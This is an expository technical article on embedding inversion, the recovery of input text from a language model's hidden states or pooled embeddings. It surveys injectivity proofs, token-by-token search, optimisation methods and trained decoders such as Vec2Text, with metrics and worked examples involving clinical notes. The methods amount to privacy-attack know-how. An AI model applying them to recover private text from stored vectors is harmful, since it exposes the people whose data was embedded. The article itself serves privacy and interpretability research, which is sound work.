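# Turning a language model's intermediate embeddings back into text: how it is done and how far the result can be trusted

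## Embedding sequences inside a transformer and the task of turning them back into text

Embedding inversion means recovering a text from the numbers that a neural network computed from it. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The network's layers then revise these vectors in sequence, each working on the previous layer's output. Privacy researchers study inversion because many systems store or transmit vectors in place of text, on the assumption that nobody can read them. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what networks compute internally, study it because a layer's contents would be far easier to analyze as sentences.

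### From words to vectors and on to the next word

A transformer first splits text into tokens, the words and word pieces in its fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the unfinished sentence "Thanks for all the", which becomes 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number is the index of a row in the embedding table, a matrix that holds a vector of d numbers for every token. The four rows for this example are layer 0. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in much inversion research, has a table of 50,257 rows with d = 768. A token has the same row in every text, but GPT-2 also adds a vector for its position, so a word in first place has a different embedding from the same word in fourth place.

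Next come the layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small and 96 in the largest GPT-3. At every position each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector already there:

hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ = hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aₜ⁽ˡ⁾ + mₜ⁽ˡ⁾

Here hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state, the vector at position t after layer l. aₜ⁽ˡ⁾ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and mₜ⁽ˡ⁾ comes from a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They prefer that name to "embedding" because the vector at one position often carries information about other tokens too. They also point out that information stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. This is one reason to expect traces of early words in later layers.

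To update position t, an attention layer takes the dot product of a "query" vector made from position t with a "key" vector made from each position. It turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, then adds up "value" vectors in those proportions. A language model that generates text from left to right also applies a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity so that its weight is zero. The hidden state at "for" therefore depends only on "Thanks for", and only the state at "the" depends on all four words.

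After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. At the last position, these are the probabilities for the token that follows "Thanks for all the", and "fish" is a strong candidate. To write text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

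The embedding sequence of a text at layer l is a matrix H⁽ˡ⁾ with T rows and d columns, where each row is the hidden state of one token. For the four-word example in GPT-2 small, this matrix has 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers at each layer.

### Cutting the model in two

*Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) writes a language model as two steps, Gen(Emb(s)), where Emb turns the text s into vectors and Gen turns the vectors into output text. The paper splits the model right after the embedding table, but the same notation works at any depth. Embₗ runs the table and the first l layers and returns H⁽ˡ⁾, and Genₗ runs the rest of the model. Running Embₗ and then Genₗ is the same as running the whole model.

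Gen takes vectors and writes text, but it continues the input instead of recovering it. From the hidden states of "Thanks for all the", it produces "fish". Elhage and colleagues show the same behavior in the simplest case, a transformer with no layers. The best such a model can do is predict each next token from the current one, so it outputs "Obama" when given "Barack". Despite its name, the unembedding matrix does not undo the embedding. Recovering the input requires an additional method, such as a search through candidate texts or a second network trained for the purpose. Jayaraman and colleagues use an instruction instead. Their prompt includes the line "Please copy or rephrase the input text", gives four worked examples, and then has vectors in place of the text to be copied.

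The difficulty of recovering the text depends on the layer. At layer 0, each token can be identified by subtracting the position vector and finding the matching row in the embedding table. At higher layers, the rows no longer match any table entry. Jurafsky and Martin describe the vector at a position as representing the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest ones. Giving a middle layer's matrix back to the model also creates a practical problem. Genₗ can compute the first new token from H⁽ˡ⁾, but that token must then pass through the lower layers, where attention needs the earlier positions' lower-layer states, which H⁽ˡ⁾ does not include.

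Genₗ also runs on any matrix of the right width, whether or not a text produced it. The matrices that actual texts produce at layer l make up the reachable set. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token texts, whose matrices are isolated points in a continuous space of 3,072 dimensions. The average of two texts' matrices is almost always outside the reachable set, and a matrix outside the set has no original text to recover.

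### What one has and what one wants back

Text is easiest to recover from the whole embedding sequence. Row 1 depends only on token 1, so we can try vocabulary entries until one reproduces row 1, keep it, and move on to row 2. For a 20-token text in GPT-2, this takes at most about a million trials, although about 10⁹⁴ texts of that length exist. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) recovered every token of 100 such prompts from GPT-2 small this way, using gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

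Tokens can't be recovered one at a time in this way from a single hidden state, such as the last row, because there is no row 1 to check a guess at token 1 against. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely end in different last states, so a unique answer exists, but they leave an efficient way of finding it to future work. An earlier row is even less useful because the causal mask keeps out information about later tokens. The state at "for" contains nothing about the words "all the" beyond what could be guessed from "Thanks for".

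A pooled embedding is one vector for a whole text, often the average of its rows, and is what search systems usually store. At layer 0, a plain average loses word order: "the patient thanked the nurse" and "the nurse thanked the patient" have the same average because they contain the same tokens and the same positions. Deeper layers mix context into each row, so their averages keep traces of word order. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, a trained system that guesses a text, embeds the guess, and corrects it using the remaining difference between the two embeddings. On vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens exactly, and 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main Vec2Text results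 with the published weights and also found that the method degrades easily as inputs get longer.

Jayaraman and colleagues pool each text into one vector and compress it to two or three numbers to find thinly populated regions of embedding space, but they use a full matrix with one vector per token to regenerate text.

The goal can also vary, from exact recovery of the text to a paraphrase or a description of it. Suppose the text is this invented hospital note: "The patient arrived on Monday evening with a high fever and told the nurse that she is allergic to penicillin." Exact recovery would return those twenty words in that order. A paraphrase would be "On Monday evening the patient came in with a high fever and told the nurse about her penicillin allergy." A description might be "a clinical note about a feverish patient with a drug allergy."

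Recovering a paraphrase is much easier than recovering the exact text, at least by the usual measures. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran Vec2Text on a newer OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, with 800 Wikipedia passages of 60 to 80 characters. Vec2Text recovered only 14.4% of the passages exactly, but its average BERTScore was 90.7 out of 100. BERTScore uses another language model to compare two texts token by token in context. A paraphrase is enough for some purposes. Jayaraman and colleagues, for example, don't need the exact words because they pass their decoded text to a larger model that writes a new mathematics problem from it.

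A description is the easiest output for the decoder to get right, because one like "a clinical note about a feverish patient" is true of thousands of different notes. That generality also makes it hard to check, since running the description through the model can't be expected to reproduce the original vector.

### Scoring a decoded text

Exact match is the percentage of texts recovered completely. The definition varies slightly between papers. Elaasar and Lopes ignore capital letters and strip whitespace, while *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) ignores punctuation. The same per-token error rate lowers the score more on longer texts. If a decoder got each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would recover about 72% of 32-token texts exactly and 44% of 81-token texts.

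Token accuracy is the share of positions that hold the right token. One word dropped at the start shifts everything after it, so a nearly correct text can score very low. Token F1 measures overlap in vocabulary and ignores order. In the tests by Morris and colleagues, a decoder that recovered only an unordered bag of words reached a token F1 of 51 and a BLEU score of 0.3.

BLEU comes from machine translation and rewards matching runs of words:

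BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

Here pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the decoded text that also occur in the original, counting each run at most as many times as it appears in the original. The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 when the decoded text is at least as long as the original and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the original and the decoded text. Papers usually multiply the result by 100 and often pool the counts over a whole test set. Word edit distance is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

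Now suppose a decoder returns the hospital note perfectly except that its last word is "ibuprofen". Nineteen of twenty single words match, 18 of 19 pairs, 17 of 18 triples and 16 of 17 runs of four. The product is 0.8 and its fourth root is 0.946, so BLEU is 94.6. The paraphrase, which has the allergy right, does far worse on every count (treating words as tokens and ignoring capitals and the full stop):

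| Decoded text | Token accuracy | BLEU | Word edit distance | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, but "ibuprofen" | 95% | 94.6 | 1 | wrong |
| Paraphrase with "penicillin allergy" | 0% | 45 | 13 | right |

BLEU also depends on where an error falls. One wrong word in the middle of the same sentence would lower the score to 86, because it breaks more of the runs of matching words. BLEU does not account for whether the word matters to the meaning.

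Real decoders make this sort of mistake. When Morris and colleagues inverted embeddings of clinical notes, they recovered 89% of full names and 26% of whole notes. In one of their printed examples, the decoder changed the surname Arntson to Arpson. Elaasar and Lopes did not count names or numbers separately, so their high similarity scores don't show how often such details are recovered correctly.

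All the scores so far require the original text, which someone with only a vector does not have. Distance after re-encoding can be computed without it, by running the decoded text ŝ through the same model and measuring how far the result lies from the given vectors, for instance as ‖Embₗ(ŝ) − H⁽ˡ⁾‖. For pooled embeddings the usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With a whole embedding sequence, the distance can separate correct from incorrect recoveries very clearly. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, inverted GPT-2 small's last layer and added up the squared error over ten-token prompts. The total stayed near 10⁻¹¹ for correct recoveries, and by the end of the prompt it was roughly ten orders of magnitude higher for those with a wrong token.

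Cosine similarity is a less sensitive check for pooled embeddings, at least at the precision that papers report. Morris and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.99 both for a version of Vec2Text that recovered 40.2% of texts exactly and for one that recovered 92.0%, with the same embedding model and text length. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), a final correction step raised word overlap with the original by 22.58 points for one embedding model, while cosine similarity fell across the experiment. The paper's explanation is that the correcting model had no access to the target vector, whereas the search before it had optimised cosine similarity directly. I would therefore not treat a high cosine similarity as proof that the words are right.

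Any decoded text therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it matches the vector, meaning that the model would produce the same numbers if it ran on the decoded words. The second is what we can learn about the model from a match. A flawless reconstruction proves that a layer's numbers are enough to identify the words, given the right decoder, but not that later layers use that information.

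## Whether hidden states determine the text, and recovering it exactly by search

Exact recovery requires that no two texts produce the same hidden states, because no decoder could tell which text identical states came from. It isn't obvious that transformers meet this requirement, since several of their parts discard information. Layer normalization, for example, rescales a vector to a standard size before each attention or feedforward step, so a vector and its double come out almost the same.

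A step like that merges many points of a continuous space, but texts occupy only finitely many of those points. Suppose someone scatters 1,000 dots on a sheet of paper and projects them onto a line at a random angle. The projection sends infinitely many points of the sheet to each point of the line, but two of the dots land on the same spot only if the line is exactly perpendicular to the segment between them. There are at most 499,500 such angles, one per pair of dots, so a random angle has probability zero of being one of them. Nikolaou and colleagues prove something similar for transformers, with the model's weights in the role of the angle.

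### The theorem and its proof

Let θ stand for all the weights of a model and r(s; θ) for the final layer's hidden state at the last position of prompt s. The theorem applies to transformers with a causal mask, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length K. Their weights start from a random draw and then change through T steps of gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the prediction error. With probability one over the initial draw,

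s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts of up to K tokens at once. Mathematicians call a map with this property injective.

The random draw must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so that it has zero probability of landing in a set of zero volume. The number of training steps must be finite, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The components must also be real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes them near every point. Softmax is real-analytic, and so is GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's feedforward networks. ReLU, an older activation function, is not, because it is zero for all negative inputs but rises for positive ones, whereas a real-analytic function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere.

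The proof first fixes two different prompts and considers the squared distance between their last states as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide exactly when the weights θ satisfy h(θ) = 0. Since h is built from real-analytic parts, it is also real-analytic, so either it is zero for every choice of weights or its zeros form a set of zero volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

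Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights with h(θ) > 0. If the prompts end in different tokens, they set the weights of all layers to zero, so the embeddings pass through unchanged, and give the two tokens different embeddings. Prompts of different lengths get different position vectors instead. If the prompts differ only at some earlier position i, one attention head at the last position puts nearly all its weight on i and copies over a value that depends on the token there. No trained model looks like this, but one example is enough for the argument. Randomly drawn weights therefore make these two prompts collide with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

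It remains to show that training can't move the weights onto a collision. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. The Jacobian determinant of this map is the factor by which it scales small volumes. At θ = 0 the determinant is (1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ, where w is the difference between a uniform prediction and the correct one, and this is positive for step sizes below 1. Since the determinant is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, it can be zero only on a set of zero volume. Outside that set, a training step can't map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. The starting weights that lead to a collision after T steps therefore also have zero volume. The same argument covers training on small batches, however they are chosen.

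Nikolaou and colleagues point out that an earlier result for random weights showed only that two prompts which differ at position t have different rows at position t. It left open whether their last rows might be equal. The new theorem also extends to the matrix of embeddings at any layer, because the rest of the network computes the last state from that matrix, so equal matrices would lead to equal last states.

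Someone could still build a model with collisions by hand. If two vocabulary entries have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves every hidden state unchanged. Two identical position vectors can also cause collisions if the other weights suppress every other sign of position. The theorem doesn't cover quantization, which rounds the weights to a small set of allowed values. Its "probability zero" also assumes exact arithmetic, but every computer rounds its numbers to some extent. And the theorem is about gradient descent, whereas developers usually train large models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step using past gradients. The theorem makes collisions in real models very implausible, but whether they occur is partly an empirical question.

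### Looking for collisions in real models

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code. They computed the last-position state of every prompt and compared all pairs, about 5 billion per layer and model. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. The smallest distances were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
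|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 (14B), 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances grow with depth in every model. This doesn't necessarily make texts easier to tell apart at deeper layers, because hidden states usually grow in norm as each layer adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance rises at first as prompts get longer, then levels off.

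Random prompts are a fairly mild test because most pairs have little in common. A collision seems more likely between prompts that differ only in their last token, which a token-by-token search also has to distinguish. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took the ten prompts whose last states were closest to those of other prompts, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure is right for Gemma3-1B, a Google model with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. But for GPT-2 Small, the other model tested, ten prompts with 50,257 continuations each give only about 12.6 billion pairs. They found no collisions in either model.

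Quantization did not produce any collisions either. The researchers rounded the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits and measured the last layer again. The smallest distance increased in every case, by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2. The paper says that it more than doubled, which is not true of the 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral. The paper's tables also disagree about the unquantized models. The smallest last-layer distance for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.620 in one table and 1.274 in another. Both values are far from zero, so the discrepancy affects the size of the increase but not the absence of collisions.

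### Trying one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues call their row-by-row search SipIt. The proof of the theorem also shows that different tokens after the same prefix almost surely give different rows, so only one candidate can match at each position.

In an invented example, the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and each hidden state has two numbers. The text is "a b". The given hidden states are (1, 0) and (0.2, 3.9), and the second is slightly off because of a rounding error.

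| Position | Text tried | Its state at that position | Distance from the given row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | b | (0, 2) | 2.24 |
| 1 | c | (4, 4) | 5.00 |
| 2 | a a | (3, 0) | 4.80 |
| 2 | a b | (0, 4) | 0.22 |
| 2 | a c | (3, 1) | 4.03 |

The algorithm keeps "a" at the first position and "b" at the second. In practice it stops at the first candidate within a set tolerance, so it would not have tried "b" or "c" at the first position. At worst it needs T|V| trials for a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens. Here that is six trials, while testing every two-token text would take nine.

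How much error the search can withstand depends on the margin, the smallest distance between the states that two different next tokens produce after the same prefix π:

Δ(π, t) = min over v ≠ v′ of ‖hₜ(π + v) − hₜ(π + v′)‖

After the prefix "a", the three candidate states lie 1, 4.24 and 5 apart, so the margin is 1. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still recovers the whole text if the error in each given row is less than half the margin at that position, because the correct candidate is then within half a margin of the given row and every other candidate is farther away. The error here is 0.22, well below the limit of 0.5.

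The condition is also stricter than necessary in many cases. The margin of 1 comes from the pair "a a" and "a c", neither of which is the right text. The right text, "a b", is 4.24 away from its nearest rival, so a search that picked the closest candidate would still recover it with an error of up to 2.12.

SipIt's speed comes from the order in which it tries candidates. It puts a continuous vector in place of the unknown token and uses gradients to move that vector toward a better match with the given row. After each move, it tests the nearest vocabulary token it hasn't yet tried. On GPT-2 Small, with 20-token prompts, this took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 3,890 seconds for the same search in random order. Both recovered every prompt, including the 10% made of random tokens. HardPrompts, an earlier method that uses gradients to find a prompt with a desired effect, ran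 for 6,133 seconds on average and recovered none.

The researchers also ran SipIt on larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits, using 50 prompts of ten tokens. It recovered every prompt, taking 112 seconds on average for Mistral-7B and 549 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. The paper presents this as evidence that the method tolerates noise, but if the search computed its candidate states with the same rounded weights as the target, both had the same rounding error and there was little noise to tolerate.

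### Rounding errors and depth

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) test noise more directly in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. They use nearly the same token-by-token search and point out that an exact match is usually impossible. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers slightly changes the result, and that order can vary between machines and even between runs. A search that required identical numbers would therefore reject the right token. Instead, they accept any candidate within a small distance of the target and tune that distance on 50 sample prompts for each layer.

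They then tested 1,000 new prompts of up to 50 tokens at six depths. In Gemma-2-2B-IT they recovered every prompt exactly at every layer tested, from layer 1 to layer 26, the last. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they recovered all prompts up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. The margins in these models are evidently wide compared with rounding errors. *Hidden No More*, the conference version of the work, adds that the search still works against defenses that add noise to the hidden states or shuffle them.

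The tolerance caused the few failures. Thomas and colleagues use a language model to rank the candidates, so the search typically tests about 100 tokens per position instead of half the vocabulary. If a likely but wrong token falls within the tolerance, the search accepts it before reaching the right one. This happened mainly at newlines, hyphens and accidental repetitions like "the price price was high", where the language model ranked a wrong token above the right one. Testing the whole vocabulary and keeping the closest match would avoid such errors but take much longer.

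A different kind of search recovers far fewer prompts exactly from deep layers than from early ones. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) optimized the input vectors of all positions together and converted them to tokens only at the end. It tested 479 short prompts on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. The better of its two methods at each depth recovered 53% of prompts exactly from layer 2, 48% from layer 8, 32% from layer 16, 27% from layer 24 and 4% from layer 32.

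The most natural explanation for these numbers is that the deeper states still identify the text, but the joint optimization has more trouble finding it. Dong and colleagues say that deep layers contain fewer features of the input. But Thomas and colleagues also started from the hidden states of a whole prompt, in a model of similar design and size, and had almost no failures at layer 26. The comparison is imperfect because the models and prompts differed. Dong and colleagues also report evidence that the optimization is the problem. When they optimized the input vectors directly from layer 8, gradients reached a magnitude of about 10¹². Restricting how the vectors could move kept the gradients under control and gave better results. With this restriction, they recovered most of the tokens of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, with a token F1 of 86.9.

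### Searching with vectors that are not tokens

Słowikowski and Majewski designed their search to show what happens during this kind of optimization. They still recover the text one position at a time, but they replace the unknown token with a "soft proxy", a vector of 768 numbers that GPT-2 receives in place of a token embedding. The proxy doesn't have to match any row of the embedding table. At each step, the program runs the model on the recovered prefix followed by the proxy, measures the squared error between the resulting hidden state and the given one, and adjusts the proxy to reduce that error.

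The program chooses a token only after this loop ends, which happens when the error drops below 10⁻⁴ or the steps run out. It then looks up the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the proxy, runs the model on each in turn, and keeps the first that reproduces the given state. If none does, it keeps the nearest token. SipIt instead tests an actual token after every step.

With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling only the steps raised this to about 84%, and also increasing the candidates to 10,000 raised it to 97.5%. The best result therefore depends a good deal on trial and error, since 10,000 tokens are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the soft-proxy search recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. The advantage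 of the soft-proxy search is that the distance after re-encoding shows the position at which a recovery went wrong.

The tokens that failed most often were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Of 542 failures across 450 prompts, 417 involved tokens that begin with a space, as most common English words do in GPT-2's vocabulary. According to Słowikowski and Majewski, frequent function words lie in a crowded region where many embeddings point in nearly the same direction, so a small error in the proxy can put a neighbor closer than the right token. Names, digits and technical terms have more space around them and rarely fail. In Thomas and colleagues' work, the difficult tokens were those to which a language model assigns low probability, so which tokens are hard to recover depends on the search method as well as on the hidden states.

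Some proxies matched the given hidden state closely and still led to the wrong token. The injectivity theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to prompts made of tokens, and a proxy is generally not a token. Matching 768 numbers by adjusting 768 others typically has isolated solutions, but there can be more than one. The search also stops when the error is small, before it reaches zero, so it accepts any proxy in a region around each solution. If the hidden state hardly changes when the proxy moves in some direction, the region is long in that direction, and the proxy may stop far from the embedding it should have reached. Słowikowski and Majewski suspect that such flat regions caused their failures.

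Dong and colleagues had a related problem, in that their optimized vectors tended to be longer than real token embeddings, which led to wrong tokens. They added a penalty to keep the vectors similar to real embeddings. Even so, direct optimization from layer 8 recovered only 6% of prompts exactly. Most of the text was right, with a token F1 of 87.9, but it contained stray tokens. For example, "2/2/2017" came back as "två017", where "två" is Swedish for "two".

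An undated blog post, *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, has more extreme examples. It used a trained GPT-2 cut down to its first layer, with "This is a prompt sentence." as the target. The search found input vectors whose output was closer to the target's than the output of a slightly perturbed copy of the real input was. When converted to tokens, these vectors gave strings like "srfAttachPsyNetMessage Marketable". The post concludes that trained language models can't tell gibberish from language. I don't think that follows, because the continuous vectors produced the close match, not the tokens. The relevant test would be to run the model on the gibberish text, and the theorem implies that the resulting states would almost surely differ from those of the original sentence.

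### Recovering a text from the last position alone

Every exact recovery so far has required the hidden states at every position. A company that runs the upper layers of someone else's model would have them, for example, but someone who stored only the state at each text's last position would not. That one state also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient way to find the prompt from it.

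Without the earlier rows, a search has to guess the whole text at once, and the theorem does not guarantee that a guess with nine of ten tokens right will produce a closer last state than an unrelated text. Continuous inputs are also less useful here. Ten input vectors in GPT-2 have 7,680 adjustable numbers, but the last state imposes only 768 conditions on them. A 6,912-dimensional family of continuous inputs therefore typically matches the state exactly, and nearly all of them correspond to no text.

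*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar task. Its method, SODA, starts from the logits, the next-token scores that a model computes from its last hidden state. GPT-2 computes 50,257 scores from the 768 numbers in that state, so the full list of scores generally determines the state after final normalization. SODA therefore has roughly the information in the last state, and no information about earlier positions beyond their influence on that state.

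SODA gives each input position one adjustable number per vocabulary token and turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The input at that position is the weighted average of all token embeddings. At every step, the program adjusts the numbers to bring the logits closer to the target. It also takes the highest-weighted token at each position and checks whether the resulting text reproduces the target logits. To avoid getting stuck, it keeps pulling the numbers back toward zero and periodically restarts parts of the search. Without the pull toward zero, exact recovery fell from 79.5% to 20.0%, below the 24.6% achieved by a plain search over input vectors.

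The 79.5% is an average over random texts of one to ten tokens in TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The next-best method reached 19.7%. Success falls steeply with length, however:

| Tokens in the input | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 99.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 42.4% |
| 7 | 86.7% | 29.4% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

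Ordinary language is easier to recover than random tokens. Skapars and colleagues recovered 95.7% of inputs taken from children's stories and 87.6% of those taken from Reddit comments, again with at most ten tokens. With several restarts they recovered some natural texts of up to 17 tokens, but they recovered none exactly from a set of texts of 15 to 24 tokens containing personal data. SODA also needs to be given the input's length, and when a search fails, it is unclear whether the length was wrong or SODA didn't find the answer.

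A match was always correct in their tests, as expected if different prompts have different last states. The output text does not uniquely identify the input, because many prompts can produce the same continuation. When Skapars and colleagues gave SODA 25 words or word pieces of output and no logits, it recovered only 3.6% of the inputs.

### What uniqueness does not provide

The theorem guarantees that two prompts' states differ, but it sets no minimum distance between them, so they can be extremely close together. The amount of noise a search can tolerate therefore has to be measured, and it varies with the model, the layer and the prefix. The collision tests sampled this margin at only ten prefixes in each of two models.

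Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee that nearby states come from similar texts. The theorem holds even for freshly initialized weights, before a model has learned anything about language. A trained model may well place similar texts near each other, and Nikolaou and colleagues suspected overlapping meaning in five of their closest pairs of prompts, but that would be an effect of training and needs separate evidence. Based on the theorem alone, a decoded text whose state is very close to the given vector could share most of the original's words or none of them.

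Uniqueness doesn't assign a text to a vector outside the reachable set, and nearly all vectors are outside it. The roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences in GPT-2 are isolated points in the 768-dimensional space of last states. Cutting the range of every coordinate in half divides that space into 2⁷⁶⁸ cells, or about 10²³¹, so at most one cell in 10¹⁸⁴ contains the state of a ten-token text. Longer texts add many more points, but a finite number of points always has zero volume. For a search that has every row, the robustness condition extends the guarantee to vectors within half the margin of a reachable point. It doesn't cover vectors farther away, which may well include the midpoint between two texts' states.

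A search program can still output a text for such a vector. When no token matches within the tolerance, the programs by Thomas and colleagues and by Słowikowski and Majewski both keep the closest candidate and move on to the next position. The output consists of ordinary tokens, so someone who doesn't check the remaining distance after re-encoding could mistake it for a recovered text.

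## Decoders trained to reconstruct the text

Search rarely recovers texts of more than about ten tokens from a single vector. The usual alternative is a decoder, a neural network trained on pairs of vectors and their source texts, which generates a text for a new vector. Its output is fluent whether or not it recovers the details correctly, so its errors look much like its successes.

### How a decoder learns to write from a vector

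To build the training data, researchers run a large collection of texts through the encoder, the model they want to invert, and store each text x with its vector e. The encoder's weights stay frozen, unlike in an autoencoder, where the encoder and decoder are trained together. The decoder is usually a pretrained language model.

A language model expects a sequence of vectors of a fixed width, but e is a single vector and may have a different width. A small projection network makes the two fit. For Vec2Text, Morris and colleagues used two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them:

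EmbToSeq(e) = W₂ σ(W₁ e)

Their decoder is T5-base, a Google model with about 220 million parameters. They cut the long output into 16 pieces, each as wide as one of T5's token embeddings, and T5 processes the pieces as if they were the embeddings of 16 tokens.

The decoder then predicts the text token by token, and training lowers the next-token loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, e)

This loss is small when the decoder assigns a high probability to each correct token, given the vector and the correct tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is p(x | e), the probability of the whole text given the vector. In use, the decoder continues from its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake can lead to more.

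### Why lost details turn into likely ones

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the decoder learns has two factors:

p(x | e) ∝ p(x) · p(e | x)

The language prior p(x) reflects how common such a text is in the decoder's training data, and p(e | x) measures how well the vector fits the text.

Suppose a decoder has recovered a whole hospital note except for the drug that the patient is allergic to, which is either penicillin or cefaclor, a less common antibiotic. In the training data, 95% of such notes have penicillin and 5% have cefaclor. The vectors of the two versions differ only along one direction, where the penicillin note lies at 0 and the cefaclor note at 1. The decoder's reading of this position has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation 0.6. The true note has cefaclor, and the decoder reads exactly 1. This reading is e^(1/(2 × 0.6²)) ≈ 4 times as likely for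 a cefaclor note as for a penicillin note.

| Candidate | Prior | Relative fit to the vector | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| penicillin | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 83% |
| cefaclor | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 17% |

Cefaclor fits the vector better than penicillin does, but a decoder that picks the most probable word writes "penicillin". It would write "cefaclor" only if cefaclor fit more than 19 times as well. If the reading error were half as large, cefaclor would fit about 260 times as well, and its probability would be 93%.

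Noise in the vector can cause the reading error, but the error can also occur without noise. The last hidden state of a causal transformer almost surely identifies the text, so a perfect decoder would not need the prior. An actual decoder learns to decode its input only approximately, so a small difference between two vectors is weak evidence that their texts differ.

When a vector contains no usable evidence about a text, the decoder can rely only on its prior, the language patterns it learned in training. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a small Llama chat model wrote grammatical text when given vectors of random numbers. Decoding the same vector repeatedly produced texts with quite different meanings.

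### From bags of words to Vec2Text

Early inverters recovered little more than the words in a text. The network that Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan trained in 2020 predicted those words without their order. In 2023, Haoran Li and colleagues published the Generative Embedding Inversion Attack (GEIA), which wrote full sentences by using the embedding as the first input vector of a GPT-2 decoder. Vec2Text followed the same year, and its main innovation was to check and correct its own output.

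Vec2Text first generates a guess and runs it through the encoder. A second T5 model, the corrector, receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the guess's text, and generates a new version. Morris and colleagues trained the corrector only on first guesses, but it also works on its own corrections, so the process can be repeated many times. Beam search improves the result further by keeping several candidate texts at each step, ranked by how close their vectors are to the target.

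One example is a Wikipedia sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but described him as an artist born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974. The second had the right profession and year but the wrong day and town (Egeland). The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

Morris and colleagues compared the methods on 32-token Wikipedia passages, using vectors from GTR-base, an open encoder built for search:

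| Method | BLEU | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (Song and Raghunathan) | 0.3 | 0% |
| GPT-2 decoder (GEIA) | 1.0 | 0% |
| Vec2Text, first guess only | 31.9 | 0% |
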